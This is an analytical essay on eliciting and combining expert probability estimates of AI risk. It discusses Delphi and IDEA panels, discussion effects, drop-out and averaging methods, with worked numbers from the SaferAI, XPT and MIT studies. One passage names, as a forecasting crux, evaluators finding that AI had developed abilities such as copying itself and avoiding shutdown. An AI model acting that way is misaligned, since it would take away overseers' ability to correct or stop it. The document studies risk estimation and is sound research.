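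Good reasons can also persuade people more than they should. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of deliberation, reports that the support people expressed during a discussion strongly predicted how the group's opinion later shifted. The link was stronger when speakers justified their statements well, but no stronger when their arguments were new. If everyone on a panel has read the same books, an eloquent summary of them adds no information, so a panel that changes its estimates in response is counting the same arguments twice.

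### Experiments on discussion

IDEA panellists talk to one another, which gives them more ways to learn but also to influence each other. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2016) examined this trade-off using forecasts of geopolitical events in *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*. They found that discussion made the panellists' answers only modestly less independent, and that the groups' greater accuracy made up for the loss.

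This is the best direct support for IDEA's discussion stage, but it comes from questions whose answers soon become known. Forecasters who expect someone to check their answers have good reason to listen for facts they lack, but panelists estimating the chance of extinction by 2100 don't have that incentive.

Other evidence on discussion is mixed. In their 2022 review, Hanea and colleagues report that discussion in IDEA studies usually improves the group's estimate, and that experts tend to stay close to their first answers unless they hear a good reason to move. They also say there is little evidence on how much independence is worth giving up. In one of Dalkey's experiments, 23 people answered twenty questions, saw the median and quartiles, answered again, and then discussed the questions in groups of two or three. The statistical feedback improved eight of the medians and worsened four,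 while the discussion improved nine and worsened eight.

### Two groups in the SaferAI pilot

The SaferAI pilot shows how discussion can affect an AI panel's estimates, because Murray and colleagues published individual estimates from before and after the experts talked. They split their cybersecurity experts into two groups to keep each discussion manageable, and gave both groups the same materials. The table gives their estimates of a criminal group's chance of creating malware with an AI model when the task listed is the hardest the model could solve.

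| Task (time the fastest human team took) | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (7 minutes) | 30, 28, 35, 27 | 28, 29, 28, 28 | 25, 75, 25.5 | 25.5, 30, 25.5 |
| 2 (42 minutes) | 55, 40, 35, 42 | 45, 41, 35, 45 | 27, 25.1, 30 | 27, 28, 28 |
| 3 (123 minutes) | 40, 30, 50 | 40, 32, 45 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| 4 (244 minutes) | 55, 40, 60 | 60, 55, 60 | 35, 32 | 33, 33 |
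| 5 (330 minutes) | 65, 70, 75 | 70, 70, 75 | 37, 38 | 38, 38 |

All figures are percentages, and one member of each group answered only the first two tasks.

On the first task, Group A's answers spanned eight percentage points before the discussion and one point after it. The standard deviation fell by 86%, while the mean only fell from 30% to about 28%. This is close to what the convergence model predicts when people move most of the way to the mean. The discussion took five minutes, and the 25% baseline on the page may have helped the answers converge by giving everyone the same starting point.

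In Group B, one person's answer to the same task fell from 75% to 30% in five minutes, which lowered the group's mean from 42% to 27%. A drop that large and fast looks more like the correction of a misread question than a change in the panellist's view of malware. If so, the discussion helped to fix a mistake. But the panellist gave no reason, and might simply have given in after finding that both colleagues had answered about 25%.

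Discussion did not catch every misreading. Murray and colleagues confirmed only after the workshop that the two experts whose answers they discarded had misunderstood the question. The head counts imply that the published table omits both. Excluding them was reasonable, but it would have been better to print their answers separately with an explanation, because a misreading can look like an unusual opinion and readers now have to trust the organisers to tell them apart.

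By the last task, the two groups had come to disagree sharply about how much an AI model that can solve hard puzzles would help criminals. Group A thought it would help a great deal, because many criminal groups have limited technical skills. Group B thought it would add little, because writing real malware means handling many messy, connected problems rather than isolated puzzles. Some in Group B also doubted that most criminals could use such a model well.

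If SaferAI had run only Group A, it would have reported a 72% chance of success, 47 points above the baseline. A standard 95% confidence interval around that mean is about 64% to 79%. If it had run only Group B, it would have reported 38%, 13 points above the baseline, with no visible disagreement because both panellists gave the same answer. Either group alone would have seemed to have reached a firm conclusion. The mean of all five answers is 58%, but no panellist's answer was within ten points of it.

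It isn't clear how much of this gap the discussions created. The two groups' private first answers to the last task were already far apart, but by then each group had discussed four tasks among themselves. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard the task was and more about whether it resembled a real network. That is direct evidence that the group's shared rationale affected at least one estimate.

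Group A's discussion of the fourth task brought its members' answers closer together and also increased their mean from 52% to 58%, because two of the three raised their answers and nobody lowered theirs. Psychologists call it group polarisation when a group that already leans one way leans further after talking. With only three people, though, this shift could easily be chance.

Part of the gap may have existed before any discussion, when everyone in Group A gave a higher answer to the first task than the two people in Group B who answered about 25%. The organisers had also separated people with the same employer rather than assigning everyone to groups at random.

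Murray and colleagues suggest treating Group B's figures as a conservative lower bound, and note that this group agreed more closely. Neither point should count for much. A low estimate is a lower bound only if there is some reason to think the truth can't be lower still, and two people who have just spent two hours in the same conversation would tend to agree closely whether or not they were right. The groups' disagreement is more useful because researchers can test the question behind it. They could give people with modest skills an AI model that solves such puzzles and measure whether they get further with a realistic attack.

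### When months of argument change little

In the XPT, by contrast, four months of argument did little to narrow the gap between specialists' and superforecasters' forecasts. Karger and colleagues report that the participants most concerned about AI risk also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, despite bonuses for predicting those forecasts accurately. Psychologists call this tendency to assume that others share one's views "false consensus."

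In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a more intensive approach in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the results, and a version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Eleven "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) worked with eleven "concerned" domain experts. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and other members of the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned group. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

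| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

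The gap in the main forecast fell from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, or by a fifth. The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Persuasion may explain little of this change. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds. The organisers had also chosen people for their strong disagreement, and people picked for extreme answers tend to give somewhat less extreme ones when asked again.

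The Institute examined four possible explanations for the disagreement. It found moderate evidence against one of them, that participants were lazy, unqualified or unable to understand the other side. They put in many hours, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Their understanding may still have been incomplete. A reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point in the concerned group's own summary, that humanity's survival depends on many things going right, some of them unlikely.

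Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement between the two groups. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, usually known by 2030, would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 1.2 points, or about 5%, of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups' median members.

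No single crux did much better, which isn't surprising. People with consistent beliefs have already allowed for the possible answers, so they can't expect their own estimates to move in a particular direction. Each side may still expect the evidence to move the other side's estimates towards its own. The Institute notes that if people knew of one question likely to settle a large disagreement, they would already disagree less.

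Expectations about the more distant future mattered more. Both groups thought that very capable AI would probably arrive this century, but the sceptics expected humans to remain in charge for about four centuries longer than the other group did. The two groups' estimates were much closer over a thousand years than over the period to 2100. The longer period can't fully explain why, because the thousand-year question also counted milder disasters, such as a large fall in population or wellbeing.

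The Institute also found differences that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader of the results argued that when a long argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence against it, but those records come from short-range questions, not from judging theoretical arguments about unprecedented events.

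In both groups, members' estimates also depended on their peers' views. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether those peers would change their minds about AI risk. It is sensible to consider what well-informed colleagues think, but if they are all waiting for each other, a group can keep its estimates despite new evidence or change them all at once in response to very little evidence.

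Such limited movement is common when rivals work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Many of them thought the work had clarified where each theory applied, even when nobody gave up their theory.

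The AI collaboration did not show which group was right, but it did show that at least one group's median is wrong by a factor of about 13 or more, whatever the true probability is. The midpoint between 0.12% and 20% in ratio terms is about 1.5%, which differs from each median by a factor of about 13, and any other value is further from one of them. Readers would not have learned this from a panel that had pressed everyone to agree on 1.5%.

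### Rules for declaring consensus

Many Delphi organisers set a threshold for declaring that the panel agrees. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating in the MIT Delphi as a consensus if at least 90% of the panellists were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. They present repeated rounds as a way to distinguish a stable consensus from "premature convergence".

This rule is fairly strict. On a five-point scale with a median of 3, the 90% condition mainly limits answers of 1 and 5, because 2, 3 and 4 are all within one point of the median. The 60% condition is harder to meet, and together they prevent the organisers from announcing a consensus when half the panel answers 1 and half answers 5. But if 100 people rate a risk, ten can call it extreme and the result may still count as a consensus. That seems fine for an ordinary question, but when the question is about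 a catastrophe, those ten may have the reasons that most deserve a hearing.

The rule also can't show why people agree. If 65% of the panel gives the median estimate in the last round, they may have learned something or copied each other, and the final answers look the same either way. To tell which, the organisers would have to look at the earlier rounds. If 62% were already on the median before anyone saw feedback, conformity can't explain much of the agreement. If only 30% were, the organisers should find out what changed people's minds.

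Saeri and colleagues did not apply the rule to severity, where panellists disagreed about how much probability to put on the worst outcomes. This was sensible, because average severity can hide that kind of disagreement. Suppose one panellist is certain that a risk will cause level 3 harm, while another gives level 1 and level 5 (catastrophe) a 50% chance each. Both have an average severity of 3, so they would agree perfectly under a rule based on averages, even though the first puts the chance of catastrophe at 0% and the second at 50%.

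Applying the rule to the probabilities themselves would not work either, at least for rare events. Estimates of 0.01% and 1% are less than one percentage point apart, but the second is a hundred times the first. A rule for small probabilities would have to use ratios, for example by requiring 90% of the panel's estimates to be within a factor of three of the median.

The panel's average probabilities have a similar problem. Saeri and colleagues observe that experts put substantial probability on both middling and catastrophic harm, and take this to suggest uncertainty about how large the harm will be, but it could also reflect disagreement among the experts. The average 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities could mean that most panellists answered near 21.5%, or that a quarter answered 80% and the rest answered 2%. In the first case the panel is unsure, and in the second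 it contains two confident groups, at least one of which is badly wrong. The study's data are public, so a histogram of the individual answers would show which description is closer.

### Protecting the answers from the group

The most informative change is to run parallel groups. With 18 panellists, the organisers could randomly assign people to three groups of six, give every group the same materials and keep the groups apart until everyone has revised their estimates. If the groups start with similar estimates and end far apart, discussion probably caused the difference. If they end close together, their agreement is better evidence for the estimate than agreement within a single group, though all three may still share mistakes from the same training and reading.

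The groups should then exchange reasons and estimate again. In the SaferAI pilot, this would have let Group A respond to the point that real malware is messy, and Group B to the point that many criminals have few skills of their own. Parallel groups need more facilitators, but according to Hanea and colleagues, nobody seems to have studied how facilitators affect a group's estimates. Using the same facilitator for every group would remove one possible cause of differences between the groups' estimates.

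Panels can do something similar in writing with the method that Bolger and colleagues used. They collected answers and reasons from one set of people, then showed a selection to another set. Each person works alone, so researchers can treat individuals rather than groups as the units of the experiment. They calculated that comparing panels of five and nine would take 840 people with real groups but 120 with this method, plus a few dozen to supply the answers. A panel on AI risk could use the method to show half its members the best arguments for a high estimate first and the other half the best arguments for a low one first, then measure how much the order matters.

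A simpler precaution is to circulate reasons before numbers. Panellists record a private estimate, read the others' reasons with the figures removed, and revise before they see the median, so they have no number to copy. Experiments on feeding back reasons have had mixed results, so organisers shouldn't expect a large gain in accuracy, but they would find out how far people move in response to arguments alone. Dalkey proposed another way to reduce the median's influence, by telling each person only their own percentile. Someone who learns that 90% of the panel gave a lower answer knows that their estimate is unusually high, but not what the median is.

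Panellists should still commit to a number in private before they read anything. *Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2014) reports a Geneva experiment on political rights for foreigners, in which people had to take a position at the outset of some discussions but not others. Opinions changed most when people did not have to take a position, but those people learned nothing measurable and the group influenced them most. Political rights are more a matter of values than of fact, so this result is only suggestive for probability estimates.

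Belton, Wright and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that exchanging written reasons in groups of up to 19 people overloaded or discouraged participants. Live discussion needs smaller groups, and Murray and colleagues kept theirs to about five or fewer because larger ones tend not to use everyone's opinion.

Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform but does not remove it. Hanea and Hemming explain in *Classical Meets Modern in the IDEA Protocol* that IDEA's second estimate is private to reduce groupthink and the influence of dominant members. But the panellists have just heard one another speak, and in a small field some will recognise a colleague's argument even in writing. Bolger and Wright argue in *Improving the Delphi process* that pressure towards consensus remains even in an ordinary Delphi. They warn that a panellist's stated confidence may signal status without being a good guide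 to expertise. Organisers could therefore collect confidence ratings for their own analysis but leave them out of the feedback.

Organisers also have to decide when to stop. If they stop when the panel agrees, they give people who want to finish a reason to agree. It is better to stop when the answers are stable, such as when fewer than one panellist in ten has changed an estimate by more than a factor of 1.5 since the previous round. Under that rule, a panel like the adversarial collaboration could finish with two clusters of opinion instead of running until one side gave up. Organisers need to compare the same people in both rounds, since a panel can also seem to settle because its dissenters have left. Hanea and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether any stopping rule gives more reliable results, so the main reason to wait for stability is to avoid giving panellists an incentive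 to agree.

Whatever rule they use, organisers should publish the disagreement that remains. The Institute for the Future recalls that answers in early Delphi studies occasionally split into two distinct opinions, which people considered useful because it made each side's reasoning clear. Hanea and colleagues likewise mention an argument for giving decision-makers separate estimates when rival schools of thought produce very different ones. A minister who reads only "58%" can't tell that the SaferAI experts were divided over what the puzzles measure. If the minister instead read "about 72% if skill at puzzles carries over to real attacks, and about 38% if it mostly doesn't", they could ask someone to find out whether the skill carries over.

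## Keeping panellists to the end

When people leave a panel between rounds, its estimate can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 panellists answer the first round. Sixty put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and forty put it at 15%, so the mean is 6.6%. If half of the second group then drops out and everyone else repeats their answer, the mean falls to 4.5%. The panel also appears to agree more, because 75% of its members now answer 1%, up from 60%.

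| | Say 1% | Say 15% | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 60 | 40 | 6.6% | 1% |
| Half of the worried group leaves | 60 | 20 | 4.5% | 1% |
| Half of the other group leaves | 30 | 40 | 9.0% | 15% |
| Half of each group leaves | 30 | 20 | 6.6% | 1% |

If the less worried people leave instead, the mean rises to 9% and the median jumps from 1% to 15%. When both groups lose half their members, neither average moves, so a high drop-out rate does not bias an estimate by itself, though it does make it noisier. The size of the shift depends on how much the leavers differ from the stayers:

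change in mean = share who leave × (stayers' mean − leavers' mean)

In the first case that is 0.2 × (4.5 − 15), or −2.1 percentage points. The rule for experts who decline an invitation has the same form, but organisers know more about panellists who leave, because they have already answered at least once.

Evidence on who leaves is limited. In their 1999 review of Delphi, Rowe and Wright describe a study by Bardecki (1984) in which people with extreme views were more likely to drop out than people near the group's average. The study was not fully controlled, but it suggests that some of the consensus in Delphi panels comes from dissenters leaving. When panellists estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe, most answers are low and a few are very high, so losing the people furthest from the average would usually lower the mean.

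Sceptics also have reasons to leave. One person who withdrew from the XPT recalled how tedious it was to reword the same general scepticism about existential risk for a series of slightly different questions. Someone who thinks all the risks on a list are negligible has little to say about any of them, and may well get bored sooner than someone who finds them frightening. If so, drop-out would push the panel's estimate up. Organisers therefore can't assume which way drop-out moves the estimate and have to check their own data.

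### How many people finish

In the MIT Delphi, 214 of the 272 panellists completed all three rounds. Karger and colleagues report that 72 of the 89 superforecasters and 39 of the 80 experts who began the XPT completed all four stages, so 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out.

| Panel | Started | Finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, MIT Delphi | 272 | 214 | 79% |
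| XPT, superforecasters | 89 | 72 | 81% |
| XPT, experts | 80 | 39 | 49% |
| Murray and colleagues, SaferAI pilot | 9 | 7 | 78% |

Experts left the XPT at a higher rate than superforecasters, which would have distorted a pooled estimate. If every expert had answered 3% for extinction from AI and every superforecaster 0.38%, the overall mean would have fallen by a fifth, from 1.6% at the start to 1.3% at the end, only because experts left. The organisers avoided this problem by reporting the two groups separately, but the experts' figure could still be skewed if those who left had different views from those who stayed. Only 32 of the 80 experts specialised in AI, and if they left at the same rate as the others, about 16 remained.

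The reader who quoted the drop-out rates suspects that the experts willing to take part in such an unusual project were especially open to unorthodox ideas, and so more receptive to arguments that AI could end humanity. This is speculation, but anyone with the individual forecasts could partly test it by checking whether the experts who dropped out had started with lower estimates of AI risk.

A small panel can shrink quickly, as it did in the SaferAI pilot. Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts, and eleven accepted. Two could not attend, and two more had to leave after the first hour of a two-hour workshop. If the two people who had misread the question are excluded, the estimates for the three hardest tasks come from five people, a quarter of those invited.

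With so few panellists left, the combined mean depends heavily on which ones stayed. On the hardest task, the two discussion groups averaged 72% and 38%, with a combined mean of 58%, and each group had lost one member by then. If both leavers had come from the group with the higher estimates, the combined mean would have been about 51%. If both had come from the other group, it would have been about 65%. Both figures assume that the person who stayed instead would have given their own group's average.

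### Panellists who stay but stop trying

Completion rates don't distinguish a panellist who rereads every argument from one who clicks through the last round in five minutes. The XPT participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement describe several ways their effort faded. One spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics and found that everything took longer than expected. Other people's comments usually took more than a week to arrive, and by then this participant had forgotten the details and could only go by their own notes. Many of the other participants' notes seemed hastily written, which made them hard to read.

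Another participant pointed out that the superforecasters and experts began exchanging views only after months of work, when the rules no longer required anyone to post in the forum. That may help explain why so few of them changed their minds. But the same participant thought other causes were more important. The later adversarial collaboration supports this view, because the two sides remained far apart despite more effort.

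At 90 minutes per estimate, one round of SaferAI's full 50-estimate ransomware questionnaire would have taken 75 hours. Nobody will spend 90 minutes on each of the 50, so the later estimates probably get less thought. Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts for their other scenarios, partly because human panels are hard to scale up.

The MIT questionnaire was long too. For each risk, Saeri and colleagues asked panellists to give ten severity figures (five levels in two scenarios), rate the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor and 14 industries, and rate how responsible each kind of actor was for addressing the risk. That makes 38 numbers per risk, or about 300 for a panellist who rated eight risks, before any revisions.

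Tired panellists make different mistakes. Some will move towards the group's median to avoid defending an unusual answer, some will leave their first answer as it is, and others will give a round number. Rounding 48% to 50% hardly matters, but someone who believes a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance and writes 1% has multiplied their estimate by ten.

Organisers can look for fading effort in the length of the written reasons, the time spent on each page and the share of round numbers. None of these is reliable on its own. An expert who has thought about a question for years may need only a minute to answer it, and someone who believes 5% is about right should write 5%. A sharp change in these measures between the first and last questions is more informative, especially if panellists see the questions in different orders.

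### Checking whether the losses matter

The easiest check is to compare the first-round answers of the people who left with those of the people who stayed. In the opening example, the leavers had all said 15%, while the stayers' mean was 4.5%, so the problem would be obvious. The published answers from the SaferAI pilot allow a similar comparison. After discussion of the second task, the last one that everybody answered, the mean was 34.5% for the two leavers and 36% for the five stayers. That is reassuring, although two people are too few to show much. One of the leavers had first answered 75% on the easiest task, but had moved close to the group's estimates before leaving.

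Comparing the mean estimates of leavers and stayers can miss the pattern Bardecki found. Suppose that 20 panellists say 0%, 60 say 10% and 20 say 20%. If half of each outer group leaves, leavers and stayers both have a mean of 10%, but the share of the panel at the median rises from 60% to 75%. Organisers should therefore also compare how far leavers and stayers were from the median, again measuring that distance as a ratio for small probabilities.

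Organisers also need information about the people who left. The supplement to the MIT study gives a gender for 269 of the 272 panellists but a region for only 211, close to the 214 who finished. If the missing regions belong mainly to people who dropped out, nobody can tell whether the panel lost more members from some regions than from others. Asking for region and employer at the start would prevent this.

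Next, the organisers should recalculate the results of every round using only the people who answered all of them, a group statisticians call a constant panel. Suppose that in the opening example, the 80 people who remain after half of the worried group leaves then revise their answers, lowering their mean from 4.5% to 4%. A report that gives only the overall mean for each round will show a fall from 6.6% to 4%, which readers may attribute to the discussion. The constant panel shows that people changing their minds accounted for only 0.5 percentage points of the fall, while the other 2.1 came from people leaving.

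This calculation separates the two causes, but the constant panel's 4% still represents only the people who stayed. For an estimate that represents the original panel, the organisers could start from 6.6% and subtract the half point by which the stayers lowered their estimates, which gives 6.1%. That assumes the leavers would have revised by as much. They might not have, particularly if they left because the feedback annoyed them.

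Organisers can test how much depends on such assumptions by giving the leavers extreme answers and recalculating the result. This works well for the XPT's superforecasters, of whom 17 left and 72 stayed. The full group's median would have been the 28th lowest of the stayers' answers if all 17 leavers had ended up below everyone else, and the 45th lowest if they had all ended up above. Both are fairly near the middle of the 72.

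The same exercise sets no limit on the experts' median. Since 41 left and 39 stayed, the leavers' final forecasts could have put it anywhere. If all 41 had settled on 50%, the median would have been 50%. This is why losing more than half of a group is much worse than losing a fifth. Nobody thinks the leavers all settled on 50%, and the organisers have their earlier forecasts, which Karger and colleagues include in their analyses where relevant.

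Means of small probabilities have a different problem, which is that missing answers could raise them much more than lower them. Suppose that 79 of 100 panellists stay and their mean is 1%. If all 21 leavers would have said 0%, the full mean is 0.8%, and if all of them would have said 100%, it is about 22%. The lower limit is useful, but the upper one is too high to be informative. It makes more sense to calculate the upper limit by giving the leavers a high answer that somebody on the panel actually gave. If that answer is 20%, the upper limit becomes 5%, which is still about six times the lower limit.

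### Carrying answers forward

Saeri and colleagues reduced the work in later rounds by pre-filling the form with each panellist's earlier answers. Returning panellists could review them and change only the ones that now seemed wrong. This was probably necessary because the form had about 300 numbers, and it may have helped the study keep 79% of its panel over three months.

The drawback is that an answer nobody looked at is indistinguishable from one that someone reconsidered and kept. If 10% of the answers change in the final round, the panellists may have reconsidered all their answers and found that 90% still seemed right. Or they may have reconsidered only a fifth and changed half of those, in which case many of the other answers would also have changed if anyone had looked at them. A rule that ends the study when few answers change would end it in both cases, even though only the first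 panel has settled.

Besides saving time, pre-filled answers may lead to less false consensus than starting each round with a blank form. If tired panellists keep their first answers instead of drifting towards the median, the final spread of opinion is closer to what they thought independently. However, the final estimate also reflects less learning.

A simple improvement is to put "keep" and "change" buttons beside each earlier answer, so that panellists have to respond to each one, though they can still click "keep" without thinking. A better way to test whether pre-filling hides changes of opinion is to leave a few randomly chosen answers blank for each panellist. If panellists substantially change 30% of the answers left blank but only 10% of the pre-filled ones, pre-filling has hidden many changes. Some of the difference will be noise, because people who have forgotten their first answer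 won't reproduce it exactly, so the organisers should count only large changes, such as those by more than a factor of two.

Organisers can also carry forward the last answers of people who have left. In the MIT study, the sample size for each risk, from 34 to 163, matches the number of the original 272 panellists who claimed expertise in it, so the averages may include answers from some of the 58 who did not finish. Keeping leavers' answers prevents the kind of shift in the opening example. But the result then combines answers from people who have seen all the arguments and people who haven't, so a report should give it both with and without the leavers.

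### Keeping people and their attention

Shortening the questionnaire is probably the best remedy, because it reduces both kinds of loss. Organisers can keep every topic by giving each panellist a random half of the questions, which halves the work but also halves the number of answers to each question. For dangerous capabilities in the MIT study, this would widen the 95% interval from about ten percentage points to about thirteen. That seems acceptable, since readers can see the random noise in the interval but not the bias from tired or missing panellists. A panel of nine would have too few answers to each question if the number were halved, so its organisers have to ask fewer questions.

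One XPT participant suggested giving experts only the questions in their own field and having them work in teams of three to five. Limiting the questions would save effort but add to the self-selection that already affects who rates each risk. Small teams might make people feel that others would notice if they left, although the SaferAI pilot had groups of that size and two people still dropped out.

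Pay helps to some extent. Another XPT participant, who found the tournament a drag at times, stayed because of a commitment made at the start, a belief that the world needs more forecasting, and the money. But half of the experts left the same tournament. Murray and colleagues paid $200 to those who could accept it, but some employers may not allow this. Money may also keep some kinds of people more than others. If a payment persuades graduate students to finish but means little to senior engineers at AI companies, it will raise the completion rate but make the remaining panel less balanced. Paying people to finish also doesn't ensure that they read the arguments, so it would be better to tie part of the payment to specific work, such as replying to two opposing rationales in each round.

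Shorter gaps between rounds should help people remember why they gave an answer. The MIT rounds were a month apart, and one XPT participant who waited more than a week for comments had forgotten the reasoning by then. But even if a study takes only an afternoon, organisers can't count on everyone staying to the end. The SaferAI pilot lost 22% of its attendees in two hours, and the MIT Delphi lost 21% over three months. The pilot had only nine people, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

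Some panellists will leave whatever the organisers do, so it makes sense to ask the most important question first in every round. Someone who gives up after ten minutes will then still have updated the estimate that readers care about most. Organisers should also send anyone who withdraws a two-line message asking for their current estimate and their reason for leaving. The reason can show which way the final figure is likely to be wrong. If most leavers cite a new job or a sick child, their departure probably hasn't biased the estimate much. If many say the questions seemed pointless because the risks are imaginary, the remaining panel's estimate is probably higher than the original panel's would have been.

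## Combining the estimates

After the last round, the organisers usually combine the panel's answers into a single number. Five panellists might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The organisers could report 1%, 1.6% or 7.3%, depending on the kind of average they choose, and each figure would correctly summarise the same five answers. For a catastrophe that kills a million people, the lowest figure means 10,000 expected deaths and the highest means 73,000.

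### Three ways to average

The median is the middle answer, here 1%. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, here 36.6 / 5 = 7.3%. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

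The five odds are about 0.0010, 0.0050, 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.4286. The fifth root of their product is 0.0163, which gives a probability of 1.6%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds leads to the same result, so people also call this method averaging log odds.

Changing one answer at a time shows what each average depends on.

| Change | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
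| None | 1% | 1.6% | 7.3% |
| 30% becomes 60% | 1% | 2.0% | 13.3% |
| 1% becomes 4% | 4% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 1% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| 0.1% becomes 0% | 1% | 0% | 7.3% |

The highest answer supplies 82% of the arithmetic mean, and the low answers hardly affect it. The median depends on the answer in the middle. The geometric mean responds to ratios, so a panellist who gives a tiny probability can pull it down a long way, and a single answer of zero makes it zero.

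The arithmetic mean is the right choice if one panellist has the correct probability and nobody can tell which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument, and adds that the averaged probabilities still sum to 100%. Suppose three experts assess three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. The arithmetic mean for each outcome is a third, but the geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, so the three add up to only 97.4%. An analyst could rescale them to 100%, but then the estimate for one outcome would depend on whether anybody had asked about the other two.

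One reason to use the geometric mean is that a very low answer may contain information. If an outsider says 10% and a virologist says 1 in 1,000, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 1%. If the virologist instead says 1 in 100,000, the arithmetic mean is still about 5%, but the geometric mean falls to 0.1%. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who followed the same evidence but stopped at different times. The experts who had seen the most evidence tended to give the most extreme answers, so averaging log odds worked better than averaging probabilities. The commenter says log odds and medians also do better on real yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. But most of those questions are about events much more likely than human extinction, and an extreme answer about AI may come from temperament as easily as from evidence.

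Two more examples from that discussion show why no formula can settle the matter. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying. In the second, ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine work out from the length of the sequence that the chance is around 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that every known variant of the COVID-19 virus contains it, and says 1 in 10. The estimates are the same in both cases, so organisers have to read the reasons to learn that the tenth person is badly wrong about the lottery but the only one worth listening to about the virus.

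The best way to combine the estimates also depends on their purpose. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention usually cares about expected deaths, which rise in proportion to the probability of catastrophe. It should therefore use the arithmetic mean if it thinks each panellist is equally likely to be right. If it wants to know what a typical panellist believes, the median is the better choice.

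Even the arithmetic mean can mislead if the analyst averages the wrong quantity. If one panellist puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% a year and another puts it at 0.1%, their mean is 2.55% a year, which implies about an 8% chance of a century without catastrophe. But the first panellist's estimate implies a 0.6% chance and the second's implies 90%, which average about 46%. The results differ because each safe decade is evidence for the lower estimate, and compounding the average rate leaves that evidence out. Organisers should therefore convert each answer into the quantity the decision depends on before averaging.

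### Zeros and outliers in the XPT

The XPT's organisers reported medians, and the individual forecasts show how much that choice mattered. A published analysis converted the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 into annual risks and averaged the nonzero ones in several ways.

| Average | Annual risk | Risk by 2100 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | 0.4% |
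| Median | 0.013% | 1.0% |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.12% | 9% |

The highest average is about 22 times the lowest, a bigger gap than the factor of about eight between the specialists' median and the superforecasters'. The averages differ so much because the forecasts vary widely, with the annual risk at the 95th percentile about 489,000 times the risk at the 5th. The analysis averaged annual rates, and averaging the forecasts for 2100 directly would give a mean lower than 9%.

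Seven of the 163 forecasts were exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters. Nobody can know that AI will not cause extinction, so some of these people probably meant "too small to bother with". Leaving out the zeros is convenient, but it removes the most sceptical members of the panel. Replacing the zeros with a small number keeps their forecasts in the average, though the analyst then has to choose the number. If the seven had said one in a million per year, the geometric mean would fall from 0.0055% to 0.0046%. If they had said one in a trillion, it would fall to 0.0025%. It would be better to ask anyone who enters zero which of those they mean. The arithmetic mean and the median can include zeros as they stand.

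High outliers cause the opposite problem. For extinction from AI by 2030, the median superforecaster estimate was 0.0001% and the highest was 10%. With 88 superforecasters, that one answer adds 0.11 percentage points to the arithmetic mean, more than a thousand times the median. The person who gave it may have had a serious argument or may have misread the question. Using the median would limit the effect of a mistake, but it would also limit the effect of a good argument, so the organisers need to find out which it was.

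### Extremizing

Some analysts push the average further from 50% after calculating it. This is called extremizing, and a common way to do it is to raise the pooled odds to a power a that is greater than 1:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)ᵃ

The reason is that each panellist may hold only part of the evidence. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0% to 100%, all equally likely beforehand. An expert who sees one flip come up heads should put the chance of heads on the next flip at two-thirds. If two experts see different flips and both see heads, the right answer is three-quarters, so their average of two-thirds is too cautious. If they saw the same flip, two-thirds is correct. As a general rule, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends averaging when the experts' evidence overlaps heavily and something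 closer to adding when it doesn't.

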